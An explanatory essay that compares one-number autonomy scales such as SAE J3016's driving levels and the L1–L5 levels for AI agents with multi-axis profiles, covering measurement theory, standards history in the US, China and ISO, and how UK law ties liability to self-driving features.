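# The Case for Simple Autonomy Levels: What One-Number Scales Gain and Lose

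## What a single autonomy level records and what it leaves out

An autonomy level is a single ranked category for how far a system acts without human involvement. The most familiar examples come from cars, where a "Level 2" feature steers while a person watches the road and a "Level 4" feature needs nobody watching. Researchers have more recently built similar scales for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions with tools, often over many steps. The main alternative is a multi-axis profile, which rates a system separately on several properties, such as how much it does alone and what it can affect, without combining the ratings.

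A profile holds more detail than a single level, but people disagree about whether the extra detail justifies the work of collecting, explaining and enforcing it. Settling this requires knowing fairly precisely what a level records, starting with what kind of number it is.

### What sort of number a level is

The usual terms for types of scale come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales by what their numbers mean. The numbers on a nominal scale are only names, like those on football shirts. The numbers on an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, give an order but don't measure the distance between categories. Interval scales such as Celsius have equal steps, and ratio scales such as length also have a true zero.

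Autonomy levels are ordinal. Level 4 is above Level 2, but it does not mean twice as much autonomy, and the step from Level 1 to Level 2 may be much smaller than the step from Level 4 to Level 5. By Stevens's test, a statistic is legitimate on an ordinal scale only if it remains valid under any relabelling that keeps the order. This allows medians and percentiles but not means and standard deviations.

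Suppose a company runs two teams of three agents. The first team's agents are at levels 1, 2 and 5, and the second team's are all at level 3. The means are 2.67 and 3, so the second team looks more autonomous. But only the order of the levels means anything, so the company could call the top level 10 instead of 5. The means would then be 4.33 and 3, and the first team would look more autonomous, though no agent had changed. The medians are 2 and 3 under either numbering.

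People average such scores anyway. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, scores each agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions and takes the mean. An agent that scores 3 on one dimension and 1 on the other eleven averages 1.17, barely above the minimum. The scheme also uses the highest single score in setting the final tier, which corrects much of this problem. Stevens himself allowed that "illegal" averages often lead to useful results, but warned that they mislead to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal.

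### The six levels of driving automation

Most later scales are modeled on J3016, which SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, first published in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is the usual reference for carmakers and regulators. A technically equivalent document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is also in force, though ISO has marked it for revision.

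J3016 defines its levels in terms of the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination and route. A driving feature's level depends on the answers to five questions. Does it control either steering or speed? Does it control both at once? Does it also watch the road and respond to what happens there? Does it handle the fallback, which is whatever must happen when the system can no longer drive? Does it work only within an operational design domain, a set of conditions such as road type, speed and weather?

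| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | User, on request | Limited |
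| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2 and below, the human is driving and must watch the road, even if their hands do little or nothing. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole dynamic driving task while engaged, including watching the road. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when the system alerts them, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4, the person can be asleep, and the car brings itself to a stable stop if something breaks or the motorway ends.

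An autonomy level describes a single feature rather than a whole car. SAE International gives the example of one vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The phrase "a Level 4 car" is therefore imprecise for most cars on sale.

Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 of the SAE scale moves some work from the person to the machine, but the step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only where the machine can do that work. SAE International acknowledges that who does the driving and under what conditions are independent matters, and that for simplicity the taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore needs both the level and the operational design domain, a pair that J3016 calls a usage specification. Although this is the best-known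 one-number scale in the field, most people who quote it give the level without the operational design domain.

The conditions a system can handle, which its level leaves out, can matter more than the level itself. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. SAE International points out that a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Ranking the two technologies by level would therefore put the simpler one higher.

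This may be why J3016 calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". That is hard to take literally, because labels on a nominal scale can be swapped freely, and swapping Levels 2 and 4 would break the order of the table above, where the machine's share of the work grows from row to row. Elsewhere SAE International describes a "step-wise progression through the levels". The levels are best read as ordinal in how much the machine takes over, with no ranking of merit, sophistication or safety. J3016 also has no fractional levels such as 2.5. A Level 3 feature that can usually stop itself safely is still Level 3, since a person must be ready for the times it can't.

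A level also leaves out how well the car and the human perform, because it describes only how they are meant to divide the driving. According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it based on the design. A prototype designed for Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still officially responsible for fallback.

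### Five levels for AI agents

A scale for computer agents needs different questions from a scale for cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. To show how that role varies, the paper uses the same agent, model and tools at each level, with the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

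At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does the browsing, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The user and agent share a plan and split the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and direction. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.

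At L4 the user is an approver. The agent consults the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. At L5 the user is an observer who can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

Each level also requires the developer to supply certain controls. An L2 agent needs a way to hand work back and forth. An L4 agent needs a way to request approval, and settings that let the user decide what requires it. This makes the scale more useful than a bare ranking, because a designer can use the level to find which controls an agent needs.

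The drawback is that the level leaves out capability, tools and surroundings by design. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on an agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has a browser and a terminal but often checks in with its user has low autonomy and high agency. The autonomy certificates they propose for agents are each tied to stated technical specifications and a stated environment, and a new tool can invalidate them, so the level comes with a separate description, as it does in J3016.

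Less obviously, a level doesn't record whether the user is a person. In this framework, the "user" is whoever issues the request, which can be another AI. An L3 agent might consult only a second program, with no human involved. Readers who want to know how closely humans are involved therefore need to know who the user is as well as the level.

The level numbers also mean different things for cars and agents. A passenger has nothing to do when a Level 4 feature is driving, while an L4 agent still has an approver.

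### A profile with four axes

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on four six-grade axes, which are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The autonomy axis adapts the driving levels and measures how far an agent acts without direction from its principal, the person or group it works for. Efficacy is the agent's power to affect its environment. Goal complexity is how intricate a goal the agent can pursue, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

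| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E), with an example | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes and changes nothing | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task, the rest under direct oversight | Constrained impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One specific task |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Constrained impact through human intermediaries | One goal, longer sequence of actions | A family of related tasks |
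| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Constrained impact on the physical world | Splits a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Intermediate impact on the physical world | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | All tasks, no oversight | Comprehensive impact on the physical world | Generates its own goals, interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

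In their ratings, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a general-purpose language model from 2024, both get A.3 for autonomy, so an autonomy scale alone would not distinguish them. AlphaGo's other ratings are E.1, GC.2 and G.1, because it pursues one goal in one game and cannot affect anything outside it. Claude's are higher, at E.3, GC.4 and G.3, so the same rules would not suit both systems.

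The profile still has the limits of ordinal scales because it consists of four of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo driverless car at A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the car is higher on autonomy and efficacy, equal on goal complexity and lower on generality. The profile provides no way to weigh these axes against each other, so it doesn't show which system is more of an agent. It is a partial order, meaning it ranks some pairs of systems but not others. A single level always ranks two systems or ties them, which is convenient for an official filling in a form, but the result is sometimes wrong.

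The efficacy axis even includes arithmetic that isn't valid on ordinal scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel read each grade off a grid that crosses degree of impact (constrained, intermediate, comprehensive) with type of environment (simulated, mediated by humans, physical). If the categories on each scale are numbered from 1 to 3, the grade in every cell equals the sum of the two ranks minus one. Constrained impact on the physical world therefore gets the same grade, E.3, as intermediate impact through human intermediaries. That tie is justified only if the steps on both scales are the same size, which the definitions don't establish. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do describe the grid as a heuristic whose weightings may need adjusting.

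Other profiles use different axes. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) organise the evaluation of agents around environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence, which is consistency across memory, context and intent. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores each of seven dimensions twice, once while the agent works on a user's task and once while it is idle. It then averages each set of scores into a composite, although it maintains that the meaningful output is the profile of individual dimensions.

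### Two agents at the same level

A company might use two agents. The first sorts one employee's mailbox by reading, labeling and filing incoming messages, and it stops for confirmation before permanently deleting anything. The second manages the company's money. It reads invoices, checks them against orders in another system, schedules transfers and moves cash between accounts at several banks, and it stops for approval of any payment above a limit set by the finance director.

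Both are L4 on the user-role scale. From that rating, a buyer learns that the agent will work alone most of the time and that somebody has to be available to approve things. A developer learns which controls to build. An auditor learns where to look for trouble, since Feng and colleagues single out stored passwords and bored users who approve everything as hazards of L4.

Suppose both approvers get bored and approve everything. The mailbox owner notices a missing message and restores it from the bin or, at worst, asks the sender for another copy. The finance director finds that six payments have gone to a fraudster. The autonomy level is the same before and after the approvers stop checking, and it doesn't show that one failure would be a nuisance while the other might bankrupt the company.

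A second axis can record this difference. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep the five autonomy levels, with small changes, and add five levels of agency. The fourth agency level covers changes to outside systems that are easy to undo, and the fifth covers changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They argue that autonomy concerns whether a person must approve an action, while reversibility is a property of the action itself. They also argue that the more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a human has to catch its errors, so the less power it can safely have. On that view, L4 may be reasonable for the mailbox but reckless for the bank accounts.

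Here is how the two agents might compare. The grades are illustrative, and someone else could reasonably set a few of them one step higher or lower.

| | Mailbox agent | Money agent |
|---|---|---|
| User-role level | L4, approver | L4, approver |
| Agency level | 4, cheap to undo | 5, costly to undo |
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.3 |
| Efficacy | E.2 | E.3 or E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.1 | GC.3 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.2 |
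| Data within reach | One person's mail | Invoices, orders, bank accounts |
| People an error can hurt | The owner and correspondents | Staff, suppliers, owners, lenders |

The efficacy row was awkward to fill in because a bank transfer needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object, so it falls between two of the environment types that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define. Their profile also has no separate axis for reversibility, the difference that matters most here. Reversibility is part of how they define the environments, and they mention it as a possible later addition. A profile shows only what its designers thought to include, so advice to use one is incomplete unless it says which axes to include.

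Specialists in a field can choose well which details to record beside an autonomy level. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives each agent one of five autonomy tiers and six modifiers, including reversibility, the sensitivity of the data the agent may access, the impact on customers and markets, and the range of parties affected. These modifiers would distinguish an agent that handles a mailbox from one that handles money. They supplement the tier more than they replace it.

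All of these schemes still require some judgement. Misfiling an email is a reversible action, since moving it back takes a second, but moving it back doesn't undo the harm if the email contained a court deadline and nobody saw it for a week.

Defenders of simple levels can accept that the two agents differ in ways that matter to anyone who insures, regulates or buys them, and that "L4" doesn't record those differences. They can still argue that the number may be worth having. Engineers, customers and officials might all use it to mean the same thing. A law can set requirements by level, and a regulator can check an advertisement against a system's level. A busy person who would skip an eight-row table may act on a single grade. These are all claims about how people and institutions behave, and each could turn out to be false.

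## A shared vocabulary for engineers, users and regulators

An engineer, an insurer and a police officer who talk about a car that "drives itself" may each mean a different kind of machine. Defenders of levels argue that a number makes clear which one they mean. They reason that people in different professions need to refer to the same thing, and that a short ordered list is easier to agree on than a profile with several axes. They add that a convention becomes more useful as more people adopt it, even if a different one would have been better. They conclude that people gain more from sharing the number than they lose in detail.

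Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who served on the SAE committee behind J3016, argued for a common language in *Lawyers and Engineers Should Speak the Same Robot Language*, a chapter in the book *Robot Law* that SAE International lists among J3016's references. In a 2015 post for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, he used seat belts as an example. Legislators could update the old rules on whether a court may hear that an injured person wasn't wearing a seat belt. Developers could instead build automated cars that refuse to operate until everyone has buckled up, in which case those rules would apply much less often. Neither profession can choose sensibly without knowing what the other is planning, and that is hard to find out if they mean different things by "automated car".

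J3016 is meant for several audiences. SAE International (2021) says the standard is meant to clarify the driver's role, settle which systems a law or standard covers, provide a framework for technical requirements, and make communication clear and stable, with a shorthand that saves time. Smith adds the customer to these audiences. In a remark in Stanford CIS's *The Way We Talk About Autonomy Is a Lie, and That’s Dangerous*, he described the levels as a carmaker's promise to the user that the system will do certain things under certain conditions.

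To illustrate the premise about conventions, suppose 100 organisations have to describe driving features to one another. Levels are worth 1 point to each of them, and a profile is worth 5 because it holds more detail. Each organisation also gains 0.1 points for every other one that uses the same scheme. If all 100 use levels, each scores 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. If one organisation switches to the profile by itself, it scores 5, so nobody switches, although all of them would score 14.9 if they moved together. An organisation gains by switching only once 30 others have done so, when the profile is worth 8 and levels are worth 7.9.

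These values are invented, but the pattern is general. A widely used scale can be worth keeping even when it is worse than the alternative, so its wide use is poor evidence of its quality. A body with enough authority to get a third of the field to switch at once can also decide which scheme everyone ends up using. Something like this happened with the driving levels.

### Three scales for the same cars

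Lawyers contributed a good deal to the driving levels. A working group at BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, sorted driving into named degrees, from driver only to full automation, in a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE International lists the English version, dated July 2013, among its references. In May 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued a preliminary policy statement. According to the Center for Automotive Research, the statement contained five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and some basic guidance for the states.

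SAE's levels followed in 2014. In *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, Smith described the document as a 12-page report centred on six levels, from a committee that included experts from industry and government. Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) point out in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* that two competing frameworks already existed by then. In the version printed in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020), they add that NHTSA's scale focused mainly on the human operator's role and ran from "no automation" at Level 0 to "full automation" at Level 4.

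For about two years, "Level 4" was the highest level on NHTSA's scale but the second-highest on SAE's, which put full automation at Level 5. Some people in the industry and the press thought NHTSA's levels competed with SAE's, and others thought the two bodies had issued a joint standard, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

In September 2016, the US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's levels in NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), noting that there were multiple definitions and a need for standardisation. It drew its main line between Levels 2 and 3, where primary responsibility for watching the road passes to the system. The department also expected manufacturers to classify their own systems. Mobility Engineering Tech, which belongs to SAE's publishing arm, reported that NHTSA would review those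 classifications and tell a manufacturer if it disagreed. The policy was non-binding guidance, but every company that sells cars in the United States has to deal with NHTSA, so few had a reason to use another scale.

This history gives mixed support to the premise that short lists are easy to agree on. Three bodies each wrote a short ordered list, and the lists still differed. But the format probably made the disagreement easy to resolve. NHTSA could replace its five levels with SAE's six, and anyone with an old document had to renumber only a line or two. Two organisations whose profiles used different axes would have had to rate every system again, on properties that one of them had never recorded.

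The episode can't show that a list beats a profile, though, because the winning list competed only with other lists.

People also took up the numbers faster than the definitions. The 2016 policy adopts SAE's definitions for clarity, but says on the same page that they "divide vehicles into levels", when J3016's levels apply to features. It also describes a Level 3 system as one that can conduct "some parts of the driving task", although by SAE's definition such a system performs all of it while engaged. The report in Mobility Engineering Tech refers to SAE levels "zero through 6", but the scale ends at 5. These errors did little damage, since the policy put its main dividing line in the right place. But two parties can use the same number and still disagree about what it covers, and they are less likely to notice than if they had used different words.

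### The joint text of 2021

By 2021, SAE International was writing the scale with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through a joint working group that SAE said had representatives from nine countries. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, discussed the result that year with Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's magazines. Wendling believed the project arose from ISO's wish to harmonise the terms, so that regulations, standards and guidance documents would all refer to the same framework. Earlier editions also contained a fair amount of North American jargon, because most of the authors were American.

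One of the hardest questions for the group concerned people who help a driverless car from a distance. In Wendling's example, a car with no driver on board comes up behind a double-parked vehicle and must cross a double yellow line into oncoming traffic to get past, so it signals a person in an operations centre. If that person steers the car using its cameras and a joystick, they are driving remotely, and the car is Level 3. If they send instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, they are only assisting, and the car is Level 4.

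A passenger might not notice any difference between those two cars, but it would matter a great deal to a company that runs a fleet of them, because the car's level determines what the company can call its product and what kind of staff it needs. That level depends on the definitions of remote driving and remote assistance, which the group had to write because the numbers 3 and 4 alone could not settle the question.

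The 2021 edition of the joint SAE International and ISO text is still current. The two organizations opened a project for a successor in August 2023, but the planned document has a committee-draft number, which means its text is still under discussion. A legislator citing the levels in late 2026 therefore has to use five-year-old definitions. That is tolerable for a vocabulary, since a scale that changed every year would be a poor convention, but legislators should specify which edition a law refers to.

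### China's version

China issued its own national standard for driving automation levels, GB/T 40429-2021, in August 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. These dates come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used language models and consulted experts in China. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies may ignore. In 2026, China introduced a mandatory safety standard that builds on those levels. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems, except automated parking, and takes effect in July 2027.

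The Chinese levels run from 0 to 5, like SAE's, but several of the names differ.

| Level | J3016 | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Emergency assistance |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Partial driver assistance |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Combined driver assistance |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Conditionally automated driving |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Highly automated driving |
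| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Fully automated driving |

J3016 uses the word "partial" for Level 2, but China uses it for Level 1. Anyone who translated the names and dropped the numbers would put some features one level too low or too high. Numbers are easier to translate accurately than adjectives, which is a decent argument for using them and one that defenders of levels could make more of.

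The Chinese and SAE scales also differ in substance at Level 0. A Chinese Level 0 system, such as automatic emergency braking, watches for some hazards and may warn the driver or briefly take control to avoid a crash. SAE International leaves such features out of its taxonomy, on the grounds that a momentary intervention doesn't change the driver's role.

The Chinese standard also contains requirements, which SAE International kept out of J3016. At any level, a driver may ask the system to release control. The system must do so at once at Levels 1 and 2, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may do so only when the car has reached a state of minimal risk or the driver is already driving. These details come from *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (天天值得买, 2026), a Chinese article written before the standard took effect.

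The same article misstates SAE's scale. It claims that SAE keeps the driver involved in controlling the car and watching the road up to Level 3, but in J3016 the driver's part in both ends at Level 2. This is the worst place on the scale for a misunderstanding, because the step from Level 2 to Level 3 is where the person may stop paying attention.

Industry figures interviewed for the article disagreed about whether the Chinese scale would catch on. Some expected it to change little in how companies described their products, because most of the industry still used SAE's levels. Others thought Chinese companies would switch once the standard took effect. From Level 1 upwards, the two scales agree closely enough that most companies would not have had to choose between them. The Chinese authorities wrote their own names, Level 0 and requirements but kept the numbers that foreign engineers already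 knew.

### Wendling's defence of the convention

J3016 has been controversial from the start, as Wendling readily admitted to Brooke and Visnic. Wendling answered that it "is a convention". It could have been designed differently, but it is comprehensive and internally coherent, and without its framework and language people couldn't have these arguments about it.

A shared vocabulary can make disagreements easier to locate. Stayton and Stilgoe, who complain that developers exaggerate what their test cars can do, argue in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine that a car aimed at Level 4 can be no higher than Level 3 while it needs a backup driver. They present this as a consequence of SAE's own definition, but J3016 assigns the level by design, with or without a test driver on board. Because both sides use the same terms, a reader can look up the text and find exactly where they disagree,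 which is rarely possible when people argue about whether a car is "really autonomous."

Wendling's remark, however, is a weaker defence of the scale than it might seem, because people criticise any established vocabulary in its own terms. Engineers and lawyers were also discussing vehicle automation before 2014, using the BASt categories among others, so they would have had these arguments in other terms if SAE had never written J3016.

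People should hesitate before abandoning a one-number autonomy scale because it is a shared convention, but that does not show that they chose a good one. Which side of the road people drive on matters only because everyone has to use the same side. A way of classifying machines can also be better or worse in itself, because it can hide things that its users need to know.

Wendling's claim that the scale is coherent is a stronger defence, because it concerns the scale's content. Some suppliers advertise "Level 2-Plus" features, meaning something between Levels 2 and 3. Wendling replied that "there are no in-betweens". A company can't claim that its system does all the driving and also require the user to pay attention in case the system makes a mistake. If the user has to pay attention, the feature is Level 2 at most. Wendling expected competitors who know the definitions to point this out,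 which would be much harder if the industry used a loose set of adjectives instead.

Wendling described J3016 as an engineering standard that is not really aimed at the general public, and said that to follow its internal definitions "you sort of have to be a geek". SAE produced a simplified public version, but its graphic designers could not show the levels entirely in pictures. They found no correct way to draw the work of watching the road and responding to events, which is what separates Level 2 from Level 3.

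Others have responded by writing a second vocabulary for ordinary drivers. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* sorts vehicles by how people will use them, as a complement to the engineers' levels. Smith's plain-language *Driving Automation Definitions* tells readers that if they are expected to pay attention, they are still driving. It also warns that "driving" has a broader meaning in J3016 and may have one in law. So even Smith, who wants lawyers and engineers to speak the same language, had to use one of its most basic words in a different sense when writing for the public. Everyone may well need to refer to the same thing, but the levels have met that need mainly for engineers and officials.

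### Whether levels steer the technology

Critics also object that the rising numbers encourage people to see higher levels as progress. Stayton and Stilgoe, drawing on their work and conversations with developers, argue that SAE designed the levels for engineering clarity but that they now benefit developers far more than they serve the public interest. They write in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine that the levels contributed to a story of a clear problem and a race to solve it first, and that a scheme that sets a direction without establishing whether the destination is desirable "makes a poor roadmap".

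An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine is particularly critical of Level 5. It calls a category for a system without conditions "nonsensical", because every automated system works within constraints and the world around self-driving cars will have to adapt for them to work well. The article favors describing where a system works, for whom, and what has to change around it. A town considering driverless shuttles would learn more from such a description than from hearing that they are Level 4.

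Other social scientists make a related point when they call the levels performative, meaning that the levels help shape the technology they describe. If investors and ministers ask which level a company has reached, the company has more reason to work on whatever raises the number than on, say, a Level 2 feature that keeps drivers alert, even if that feature would save more lives.

The critics are probably right that many people read the levels as a ranking from worse to better. SAE International would presumably reply that J3016 doesn't rank systems by merit. That is true, but the disclaimer is inside a 40-page technical document, and headlines that cite a level leave it out.

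It is less clear how much this has changed what anyone built. Google began working on driverless cars in 2009, before any of these scales existed, and the prospect of selling rides without paying drivers would have attracted companies anyway. The levels can't have started the competition, although they may have affected how people judged who was ahead. Interviews can show that developers think in levels, but not that the levels changed their decisions. That would require a comparison with developers who used another scheme, and there are few of them because SAE's was so widely adopted.

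The criticism also applies to the ranking of the categories, not to the use of shared terms. Engineers and officials could have agreed on six named, unranked categories and still used them in contracts and laws. The BASt categories had names but no numbers. The joint text of 2021 heads its descriptions "Level or Category", which suggests that its drafters saw the problem. The value of a common vocabulary is therefore not, by itself, a reason to rank the categories.

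### Numbers, definitions and official backing

The wide use of J3016 is the main evidence for simple levels, but simplicity can't explain why SAE's scale replaced NHTSA's, since both were short ordered lists. Official backing is a better explanation. When NHTSA adopted SAE's levels in its 2016 policy, it cited the need for standardisation and did not argue that six levels were better than five.

J3016's definitions probably deserve credit for the shared vocabulary too. The document grew from 12 pages in 2014 to 40 in the joint text, while the number of levels stayed at six. In the joint text, the definitions of terms take up about 19 pages and the level descriptions about two. Other SAE committees have written documents on subjects such as manoeuvres and system architecture, and Wendling compared J3016 to a constitution that their definitions must be consistent with.

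Eley, King and colleagues (2024) give a similar history in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, written for the standard's tenth anniversary. They write that J3016 first gave engineers common terms for technical problems, and that later editions added the roles of humans, then fleet operations and remote assistance centres. SAE published the report, so a favourable view is to be expected, though Eley and colleagues do acknowledge a struggle to accommodate hybrid visions of driving automation. If their history is right, the community learned mostly through the standard's definitions rather than its level numbers.

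The ordered form still deserves some credit, for a reason specific to driving. J3016 classifies a feature by whether it controls neither, one or both of steering and speed, and by whether it monitors the road, handles the fallback and works in all conditions. These criteria allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, of which J3016 uses six.

Most other combinations of abilities describe systems no one would build. For example, a system that doesn't watch the road can hardly take over when something goes wrong. Because these abilities mostly build on one another, a single number can represent several of them and lose little information. The operational design domain is the exception. An ordered list therefore suited driving fairly well, but people in another field would have to check whether the properties of their own systems build on one another in the same way.

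The usefulness of a shared number also doesn't establish that the gain outweighs the lost detail, because people can share the number and keep the detail. A company can publish a feature's operational design domain beside its level. The number then works like a book's title, which helps everyone find the same book without being mistaken for its contents. The detail is lost only when people pass on the number alone, though a scale that makes this easy contributes to the loss.

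Chinese officials use the vocabulary in two ways. The mandatory safety standard of 2026 defines its scope by number, as Levels 3 and 4. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the National People's Congress published for comment in August 2026, instead puts the idea behind Level 3 and above into words. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, it defines an automated-driving vehicle as one that continuously performs the entire dynamic driving task in place of the driver, within its design operating conditions.

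## Legal lines that depend on a level

Chinese officials cited Level 3 by number in one text and described the idea behind it in another. In both, they decided in advance which cars would get which legal treatment. They could instead have required everyone who builds or uses an automated car to act reasonably, and left judges to decide what that meant in each crash. Defenders of levels believe that deciding in advance is better and that a level is a good way to do it. The evidence for the first claim is stronger.

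### When a rule is worth writing

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a 30 mph speed limit, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Under a standard like this, a court decides afterward whether the speed was unreasonable, given circumstances such as rain, a bend or a nearby school. A bright line is a rule with a threshold clear enough that people know beforehand which side they are on.

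The best-known economic analysis of the choice between rules and standards is *Rules Versus Standards*, by the Harvard law professor and economist Louis Kaplow (1992). Kaplow distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts give a standard its content afterwards. A rule costs more to write, because lawmakers have to investigate the question for all cases in advance, but it costs less for people to follow and for officials to enforce. Rules are therefore the better choice where similar cases come up often, and standards are better where cases are rare or have little in common.

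Suppose a rule about who is liable while a driving feature is engaged costs £2 million to write and £500 to apply to each crash. A standard costs £200,000 to write but £5,000 to apply to each crash, because each side hires an engineer. The rule costs £1.8 million more to write but saves £4,500 per crash, so it becomes cheaper after 400 crashes. A country with a few dozen test cars might never have that many, but one with a million automated cars probably would.

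These invented figures leave out the cost of wrong answers. A 30 mph limit is too low for an empty road at dawn and too high in thick fog, and a cheap rule that often gives the wrong result can cost more than an expensive standard. But people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires, and a driver deciding whether to answer a text message can't get legal advice first.

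Kaplow also separates the timing of a law from its complexity. Lawmakers can settle a question in advance and still attach many conditions to the answer. For example, a rule could let a person look away only on a motorway, below 60 km/h, in daylight, in a car that can stop itself. The case for rules over standards therefore does not favor a single level over a profile. Defenders of the single number also have to show that extra conditions make a rule too hard to learn or apply. That depends on who applies it, since a licensing official with a file can check four conditions, but someone sitting in traffic may manage only one.

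### The Law Commissions' argument

The most careful argument for a bright line in driving comes from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that advise on law reform in Britain. It recommended a new legal scheme after three consultations, which drew 404 written responses.

The Law Commissions begin by accepting that the technology is a continuum. A very good driver assistance feature may look much like a feature that needs no supervision.

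However, people are poor at supervising a machine that rarely makes mistakes. Respondents to the consultations called this the problem of passivity, and the research on it is extensive. The worst case is a feature that fails often enough to be dangerous but not often enough to keep its supervisor alert. A person who has stopped paying attention to the road can do little about an imminent collision.

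If someone is legally allowed to stop watching, it is unfair to punish them for failing to notice a hazard. The Law Commissions conclude that the law needs a clear-cut point when the user stops being responsible for the dynamic driving task, because "humans either pay attention or they do not".

That last claim is too simple as psychology. Attention comes in degrees, and the Law Commissions' own scheme depends on an intermediate state. A person using a self-driving feature need not monitor the road but must stay "receptive" to a request to take over, much as someone can hear a telephone ring without listening for it. They must not sleep, and they may watch a film only on a screen that cuts out when the request begins.

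The claim is more convincing when applied to duties. A person either must watch the road or need not, and a duty to half-watch it would be hard to obey or to prosecute. Some countries have tried something close to this. French law requires the user of a Level 3 feature to make way for emergency vehicles without waiting for a prompt from the car. Australia's National Transport Commission recommended that users stay alert for them too. The Law Commissions objected that the user might be deaf or playing loud music. They also suspected that lists of events that users must respond to would be based on what the car can't do rather than on what an inattentive person can do, so users would take the blame for the system's failures.

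That objection seems right, and it supports the argument more strongly than the claim about attention does. A bright line suits this problem because the person who has to apply it has the least time and information.

### What changes at the line

The Law Commissions proposed that a public authority should decide whether each feature counts as self-driving. Legal responsibility would then depend on whether an authorised feature was engaged.

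| | Driver assistance | Authorised self-driving feature, while engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the driving seat | Is the driver, and answers for speeding, red lights and careless driving | Becomes a "user-in-charge", with immunity for how the car drives, but still answers for insurance, roadworthiness and children's seat belts |
| Company behind the feature | Has the ordinary duties of a manufacturer | Answers to a regulator for how the car drives, and can face penalties or lose its authorisation |
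| Insurer | Usually pays when the victim shows that the driver was at fault | Pays the victim directly, with no need to prove fault |

The insurer's duty in the last column comes from an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, explains that the insurer may then try to recover the money from the company. An injured cyclist doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end.

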